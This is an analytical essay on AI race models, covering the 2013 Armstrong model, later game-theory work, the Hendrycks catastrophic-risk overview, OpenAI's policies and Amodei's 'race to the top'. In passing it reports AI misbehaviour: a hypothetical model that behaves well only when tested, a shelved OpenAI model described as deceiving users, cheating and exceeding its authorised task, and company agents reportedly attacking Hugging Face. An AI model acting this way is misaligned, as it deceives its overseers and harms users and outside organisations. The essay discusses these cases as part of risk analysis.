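# How race-centred thinkers explain AI catastrophe by labs cutting corners to compete

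## Deliberate risk-taking in the first formal model of an AI race

In several influential accounts of how advanced AI could end in catastrophe, the main cause is a race in which being first brings a large reward and precautions take time. Developers in such a race may cut corners by testing less or taking fewer precautions than they would without rivals.

An AI catastrophe could result from a deliberate tradeoff, in which the people who built the system knew they were adding risk but went ahead to gain or keep something else, such as a lead. It could also result from an honest error, in which they believed the system was safe enough on evidence that was wrong or too weak. The two causes call for different remedies. A lab that knowingly trades safety for speed needs different incentives, such as rules that also bind its rivals, because better tests will mostly confirm what it already knows.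 A lab that misreads its tests needs better tests or an outside check, and it could make the same mistake even without a rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI race mathematically. A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside also covers competition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded leader pulls rivals toward better practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that a lead gives more time for safety. These four accounts differ in how much they allow for honest error, and the 2013 model does not allow for it at all.

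### The rules of the race

Armstrong and colleagues published the model in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The print version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), appeared in the journal *AI & Society*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which everyone expects to be extremely powerful. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the safety level of the winning team only.

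A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (Teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph would need an enmity above 1, which the model leaves out.)

μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range up to 10, but if they range only up to 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

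Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real teams could reach it gradually, each lowering its precautions a little in response to the others. How low the precautions end up depends on what the teams know about capability.

### Three states of knowledge

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se by winning instead of losing.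 Its expected gain from lowering safety is therefore εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it adds ε of disaster risk to the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions, and the same cap applies to the other two formulas.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, the same weighing of gain against loss gives a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker still, which is unlikely, so lowering its safety puts at risk few victories it would have had anyway.

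When every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends only on the top two. Let s be the leader's safety level and Δ its capability margin over the second team. To overtake, the second team has to lower its safety to s − Δ, and can then expect a value of s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking is no longer worthwhile once Δ reaches se, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. A leader with a wider margin is therefore more careful, which is the part of the model closest to Aschenbrenner's argument.

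Putting numbers into the formulas helps. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the chance of disaster comes out as follows.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Everybody's capability | 5/12 | 0.67 |

If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, which rules out disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability then averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them is below 1 three times out of four, and the leader then takes less than full precautions.

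### Enmity, numbers and information

Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three states of knowledge, but does not always remove the risk. For two teams with μ = 2 that know only their own capability, the disaster risk is 1/3 at e = 1 and 3/16 at e = 0.5, and the formula still gives 1/12 as e approaches zero. At very low enmity the teams' scores bunch together, so even a tiny cut in safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

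Extra teams never reduce the risk when capabilities are either wholly unknown or wholly public. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect of extra teams depends on μ. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and when five teams' capabilities are drawn from a wide range, the winner is seldom weak.

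Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can raise the risk. The safest state is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At full enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is also at least as dangerous as private knowledge, because two teams that learn they are nearly equal will both cut precautions. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when μ and e are both low. For two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.78 if each knows only its own capability and 0.67 if all capabilities are public.

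Armstrong and colleagues use the model mainly to recommend better relations between teams, through building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest steering research toward kinds of AI where recklessness gains little. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which would keep rivals ignorant but also make agreements harder to reach.

### No room for a mistake about safety

Teams in the model can be uncertain only about capability. Each team chooses its safety level, s, directly and knows its value. A team that chooses 0.7 knows and accepts that winning will carry a 30% chance of disaster. It could choose total safety instead if it were willing to give up speed. By assumption, then, every disaster in the model results from a deliberate tradeoff. Armstrong and colleagues were aware of this simplification. One of the possible refinements they list in a footnote is to "incorporate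 uncertainty about the safety levels and the ultimate outcomes".

A small example, not in the paper, shows how much depends on this. The two ignorant teams in the table both choose s = 1 and face no risk. But if they are wrong about what their precautions achieve, and their true safety is 0.9, disaster has a 10% chance even though neither team gave up safety to get ahead. Merging the teams or making them friends would not change that figure, since both already believe they are doing everything possible.

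The model is still useful, because it shows that competent, well-informed developers could knowingly race into a disaster. But it can't show that a disaster would probably happen this way, because it doesn't consider developers who take risks unknowingly.

### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on whether people in a race behave as the model predicts. The best test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The researchers recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each participant running an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth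 each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize evenly. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 of the 471 recruits, in 172 pairs that made 2,888 decisions.

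Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60% (Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, was −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added after the first round of data collection, differed from the other two (d = 0.34 and 0.32).

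Players responded to each other's choices. When the opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis, and about 2.3 times as high in simpler ones. This finding is exploratory and needs repeating, but it is fairly strong.

The evidence that players take risks for fear of falling behind, the result in the paper's title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival's recklessness. In one full version of the analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). In the other, the cut was about a fifth and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point the other way, with leaders slightly more likely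 to choose Unsafe again.

Two features of the design limit what it can show about AI labs. Every participant had a rival, so there is no lone developer to compare them with and no way to measure corner-cutting as such. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real catastrophe would harm everyone.

The players also saw their accumulated risk on the screen, so the experiment, like the 2013 model, is about known risks. Even when the risk is known, a risky move may not be a considered gamble. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race and miscalculate expected payoffs. Such a player may choose Unsafe because of a miscalculation, and the record of moves would look the same as if it had gambled deliberately.

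### What happened to the model's conclusions

Later work has relaxed the model's assumptions, and this has weakened the finding about information most. In the 2013 version, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, a small lead only raises the probability of winning. When information is public, teams that learn they are close together still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly decides the race.

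Later work gives more support to the finding about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

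Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become, on average, a loss. Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how executives can warn about AI in public while spending billions on it, without being insincere or confused.

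In the Chicago model, unlike the 2013 model, a firm that can convincingly commit itself to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive what firms would do given certain payoffs, but this derivation is not evidence that real firms face those payoffs.

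The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, whereas real labs can watch each other and stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward, at growing or constant danger to both, until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a finite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. Knowing what a rival is doing can therefore allow a firm to stop, which is almost the reverse of the 2013 lesson, although finding out faster can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. As in the 2013 model, the firms know exactly how dangerous the next step is.

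### Letting the developers be wrong

Real developers may race because they trust themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes actors who justify speeding up by claiming, and believing, that they are better at safety than others. If a developer sincerely believes this and is wrong, it is both racing and making an honest mistake.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build on the 2013 model by letting players hold mistaken beliefs about safety. Players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A number A determines how much safety a given amount of spending produces, and a player can be wrong about A. In their example, the true value is 10. One player knows this, while the other thinks A is higher and safety therefore cheaper. If the optimist believes A is 20 and spends enough to reduce what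 it thinks is its own system's risk to 10%, the true risk is about 18%. The optimist has weighed safety against speed, but has accepted more risk than it intended because it overestimated A.

The advice changes for a government that wants to subsidise one player. If the optimist is wildly wrong, it is safer to subsidise the player who thinks safety is hard, but subsidising the optimist can be safer if the optimist is only somewhat wrong. The rule about wild optimism applies only if the winner is the one player who can cause a disaster, and Jensen and colleagues tested it by computer at many settings but did not prove it. Still, asking which team has the more accurate view of its own safety would make no sense in the 2013 model.

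The optimist in that model never runs a test that might correct its optimism, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes such a test. Its two firms do not know whether their technology is safe, and each can release it straight away or wait one period and test it. The test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a real danger. If the prior chance of danger is 20% and the test catches three dangers in four, a clean result still leaves about a 6% chance of danger. The model therefore allows for something close to an honest error, when a firm releases after a clean result and causes harm, as well as a deliberate tradeoff, when a firm skips the test to grab market share.

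Better tests help only a firm that waits for the results. Suppose the test is perfect, a safe product earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5. With a 20% chance of danger, releasing untested loses 0.1 on average in the first period. Suppose also that the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm that releases before its rival keeps 70% of the later market instead of half. That advantage is worth 0.16, so each firm releases untested whatever the other does, though they would jointly earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They also find the opposite failure when tests are poor and the two technologies are alike. Each firm then holds back, hoping its rival will go first and reveal the danger, and too few release early even to maximize their joint profit.

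The model's main weakness as an explanation of AI catastrophe is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, with no further damage. That assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than the disaster Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

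## Competition and accident in the 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks

The teams in the 2013 model always know how much danger they are accepting. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also put competition near the centre of their account, but they gave accidents a separate section. They wrote for a wide audience and argued from stories and historical cases instead of equations.

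"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional, AI races are "environmental/structural", failures inside organizations are accidental, and AI systems that pursue goals against human interests are a danger internal to the technology. In the section on races, developers often see the danger and go ahead anyway, while in the section on organizations, the people in charge usually did not see the danger before an accident, or did not look for it.

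### A 10% chance of extinction

The overview's clearest example of a deliberate tradeoff is military. Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Losing control could mean extinction, but they argue that a rational leader may still take that risk, because people fighting a war often see defeat as the end of everything they care about.

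Under the payoffs in the 2013 model, going ahead is worth 0.9 on average if it guarantees victory unless disaster strikes. Holding back is worth 0.01 + 0.99(1 − e), or 1 − 0.99e, where e is enmity. Going ahead is better once e passes about 0.1, so a leader need only think defeat is about a tenth as bad as extinction. If both sides reason this way, neither can count on victory, and both still risk disaster.

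Real leaders would not have such exact figures. A leader who accepts a risk they believe is 10%, when it is really 40%, has made both a deliberate tradeoff and an honest error. Still, leaders have continued a rivalry while believing the danger was very high. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the military race with a story in which generals give AI systems control over retaliation. The generals know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One system then detects an attack that isn't happening and fires. The malfunction is an accident, but the generals had accepted the risk of one.

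### Careful firms and natural selection

Companies face a similar problem. A firm that follows rigorous safety procedures is slower, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it either to lose ground to less scrupulous firms or to speed up against its wishes. Their evidence from the AI industry comes mostly from Microsoft. When it launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting. In an internal email, another executive, Sam Schillace, called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Schillace was clearly putting speed first, but he also wrote as if the faults could be fixed. If he sincerely believed that and was wrong, the result is partly an honest error.

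The overview's next argument depends much less on anyone's motives. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks and colleagues note that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, they base new models on the most successful old ones, and customers adopt some systems faster than others. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second may do better in the market even if nobody set out to build one that would break it.

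Selection of this kind can happen without anyone choosing the outcome. A manager who replaces a slow human check with a fast AI system makes a small and perhaps sensible decision, but thousands of such decisions could add up to a loss of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this "may not require any conscious decision". The result is hard to call a deliberate tradeoff, since nobody weighed a catastrophe against a competitive lead, and it isn't quite an honest error, since nobody examined the whole system and judged it safe.

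"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" applies the same reasoning to AI companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Many of its safety-focused employees later left to found Anthropic, which first concentrated on safety research and then came to believe it had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that many people at both companies care about safety, but write that such values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

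The evolutionary argument seems weaker for companies than for AI systems. Selection works best on large populations over many generations, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knowingly chose to change course under pressure. Anthropic, the more safety-minded of the two, has survived. In September 2026, Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both companies were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that Anthropic survived by becoming more like its rivals, and that its new shareholders will push it further in that direction.

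*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* ends its discussion of military and corporate races by saying that an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity could not recover) would most probably come about because governments and companies had failed to agree to end such races. It gives no probability for this or for the alternatives. The judgement covers both leaders who knowingly gamble and a gradual slide into danger that nobody chose, so it does not commit the paper to deliberate risk-taking as the main cause.

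### Accidents without a race

In their section on organizations, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catastrophes happen "even when competitive pressures are low". The Challenger space shuttle exploded in January 1986, when the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded. Three months later, a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people.

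The two Soviet cases are less clear-cut than the overview suggests. The Sverdlovsk facility was handling anthrax because of a military rivalry, as part of a secret biological weapons programme. At Chernobyl, the night shift did not know how dangerous its reactor could be. In its 1992 report INSAG-7, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It also found that Soviet specialists had known of some of the flaws but had not properly warned the people who ran the plant. That failure is harder to excuse than the operators' mistake, which may have been honest.

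The overview's clearest example of a pure accident comes from OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text when they flipped the sign of the reward by mistake during a code cleanup. Training then rewarded what it should have penalized, and overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The researchers gained nothing from the error, and the absence of competition would not have prevented it.

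Hendrycks and colleagues explain such accidents with the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex systems fail through interactions nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators a valve was closed. AI may be more prone to such failures, because engineers understand reactor physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. A system can also perform well for years despite a hidden flaw. KataGo, a Go-playing program far stronger than any human, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

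The main remedy Hendrycks and colleagues propose here is a safety culture, in which staff treat safety as one of their objectives rather than a constraint on their work, and can raise problems without fear of retaliation. They also want labs to have outside teams look for hazards, to give a chief risk officer real influence, and to be required to show that a system is safe before training or releasing it. This reliance on better management is slightly in tension with Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable however well an organization is managed. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by aiming mainly to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes.

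In their section on accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues also describe blameworthy conduct, such as companies treating safety as box-ticking or exaggerating their safety work. They recall that Manhattan Project scientists debated whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere until the day of the test. Oppenheimer thought the worrying calculation was probably wrong, but the team went ahead with some doubt remaining. Negligence falls between knowingly accepting a hazard and misreading the evidence about it, since a manager who never asks about the hazard has done neither.

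### How competition can produce mistakes

The overview's most useful point about motive may be that races and accidents reinforce each other. In one scenario, an intense race and weak safety practices lead researchers to mistake general improvements in AI for progress on safety, so they build more dangerous systems while sincerely believing they are making them safer.

In one of the overview's stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for the next model. The other executives think the procedures work well enough, and one adds that competitors have done much less. The company releases the model, and a hacker nearly breaches a bank with it, but the company fixes the specific problem. When the risk officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. Terrorists eventually use a later model to steal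 nuclear and biological secrets.

It is hard to say whether those executives made a deliberate tradeoff. They heard the warning, so they were not simply ignorant, but they seem to have believed the risk was small. The race gave them a low standard to compare themselves with and a reason to want the warning to be wrong. Better tests might not have helped much, because the executives had already found a way to discount the evidence.

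Another story in the overview is closer to an honest mistake. A company runs many safety tests on a new model and retrains it until it passes. The model has learned to behave well only when tested, and the company releases it believing it is safe. A slower company could make the same mistake, although it might have time to develop a better test.

### What the historical cases support

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Bhopal gas leak to show that competition causes disasters. Judging by later research and official inquiries, the Pinto is a weaker example of deliberate risk-taking than is commonly believed, while the 737 MAX is a fairly strong one.

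Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to bring the Pinto to market in only 25 months. The fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could catch fire in a rear collision. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz rebutted the popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for deaths than to fix the tank. The famous cost-benefit memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear collisions, and covered American vehicles in general. Ford had written it for federal regulators, and the Pinto's designers had not used it. But Schwartz accepted that Ford had passed over improvements to the tank partly because of their cost.

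The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann went further in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999). They found no moment when anyone at Ford decided to sell a car they believed was unsafe. Engineers followed the norms of their industry, where people expected small cars to do badly in crashes, and no federal standard for rear collisions yet applied. If Lee and Ermann are right, competition may have hurried the design, but the case is poor evidence that Ford knowingly accepted deaths to release the car sooner.

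The 737 MAX is a better-supported example. In its final report of September 2020, the Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to match a new Airbus model. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The company assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the regulator. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the regulator required simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to resist that precaution.

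The committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and weak oversight by the regulator, so the two crashes, which killed 346 people, did not result from a single calculated decision. Boeing probably did not expect the planes to crash, but it had evidence against an important assumption, kept that evidence from the regulator and had a commercial reason to do so. Of the three examples, this is the closest to corner-cutting under competition.

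In December 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant had been losing money, and its managers had cut maintenance and training and shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool. A company inspection in 1982 had warned of a possible toxic release. (Union Carbide has long blamed sabotage.) The managers seem to have knowingly reduced precautions, but the plant was not trying to be first, so the case illustrates cost-cutting in a failing business more than it illustrates a race.

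Hendrycks and colleagues classify the Challenger disaster as an accident and say that NASA was under no competitive pressure, but they also say that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety. NASA had promised an ambitious schedule and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, so it was under competitive pressure even if the space race had faded.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, not broken them under this pressure as she had expected. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several earlier flights. After each one, engineers studied the damage, judged it within a safe margin and approved the next flight. Damage that had once alarmed them came to seem normal, which Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

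The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer objected because of the forecast cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the evidence. Critics of Vaughan's reading can fairly point to this. In her account, though, the managers did not believe they were gambling with the crew. Schedule and budget pressure had already shaped, less visibly, what everyone considered an acceptable risk. An AI lab could similarly get used to troubling test results when no harm has yet followed.

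Hendrycks and colleagues chose all of these cases because they ended in disaster, which weakens them as evidence. To learn how much competition adds to the risk, one would also have to count the competitive industries in which disasters are rare. Aircraft makers, for example, compete fiercely, but commercial flying is still very safe, largely because regulation binds all of them.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and a shelved model

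OpenAI's policies since 2023 provide evidence both for and against the overview's picture of a corporate race. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company not to release a model that reaches the High threshold for dangerous capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

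OpenAI could use this clause only if it first confirmed that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

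The clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its rivals do, much as in the 2013 model. There is a reasonable case for it, since strict safeguards achieve less once a rival has released an equally dangerous system without any. But OpenAI would gain from looser requirements and also judges whether they are safe, and it could meet every condition in good faith and still be wrong about the overall risk. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

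OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition doesn't always lead labs to cut corners. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) added that OpenAI had seen what it regarded as high levels of deception.

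OpenAI tested a model, found a problem and gave up a planned release while its rivals carried on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sincere concern for safety cannot prevail. But the sacrifice was limited, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a strong product to sell. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold it. A harder test would be whether a company would withhold a model that customers loved if only its safety team was worried about it.

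Outside pressure may also have played a part. In August, TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing its AI development after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organizations. Just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. That month OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, and its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Such an overhead is a serious handicap in a race if rivals don't take it on too. In September OpenAI promised to work with other frontier labs on common standards and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

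People inside the labs seem divided about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees of AI companies, told Mills of "conflicted feelings" and continuing internal discussion about whether to stop. His account suggests that people in the labs are neither gambling confidently nor convinced that all is well.

### Expert opinion and a changed remedy

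The broadest recent survey of experts supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that races are an important risk, but not their view that races rank first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave "competitive dynamics" a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

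If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. They gave higher probabilities for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralization of power (18.0%). When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

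These figures don't directly test the overview's claim about existential catastrophe. Catastrophic harm in the study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which is far less than extinction. The categories also overlap, since a race could lead a company to release a system with dangerous capabilities. The definition given to the experts mentions releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", so a high rating could reflect fear of deliberate recklessness, rushed mistakes or both.

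With "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. This may mean the experts think the risk from races is comparatively easy to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting figures could also fall further. They add that a developer who slows down bears the competitive disadvantage alone while everyone shares the benefit, so they do not expect voluntary action to be enough.

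In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues wanted safety regulation, international agreements and perhaps a joint public project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang relied more on deterrence, in which states would discourage a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen their own AI industries. The aim was now more to make competition between states survivable than to end it.

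## Amodei's race to the top and Anthropic's changed pledge

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to gradually lower safety standards even at companies that care about safety. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues a few months later, accepts that this can happen. But he thinks a company can also use competition to raise its rivals' standards, and he defends Anthropic's place in the race on these grounds.

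### How competition could raise standards

Amodei's argument starts from the belief that someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to build it, others will get there "nearly as fast". He expects authoritarian states to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

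Amodei therefore thinks that refusing to build AI achieves little, while taking part could make the result safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

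A safety-minded lab then has to show that caution can be profitable. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, called this the company's essential bet in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. If the bet succeeds, rivals have several reasons to follow. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that one responsible company also gives regulators more reason to go after the irresponsible ones, and that the threat of a law can be enough to make rivals follow.

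Amodei told Perrigo that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by taking risks whatever the others do, though they would all be better off if they all held back. He wants to change the payoffs. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers to block outputs that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models they account for close to 5% of running costs, which a rival could save by going without them. But the rival will use them if going without would cost it more in lost staff, lost customers and trouble with regulators. The argument works best for precautions that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see. A company that stops training new models for a year gives up far more than 5%, and a better reputation is unlikely to make up the difference.

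Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he accepts that a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic faced this problem in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude, its AI model, and held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to Perrigo, the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei still thought the decision was probably right, though "not totally clear-cut". It did not lead OpenAI to wait, and an unreleased model is not a very visible example for rivals.

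Amodei doesn't expect the race to the top to work between the United States and China. He told ChinaTalk that one law can cover all Western companies, but no such authority can bind both countries. If the two are evenly matched, he said, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. He therefore favours export controls on advanced chips. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might be able to spend six months making its systems safe.

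### Unpredictable models and distracted companies

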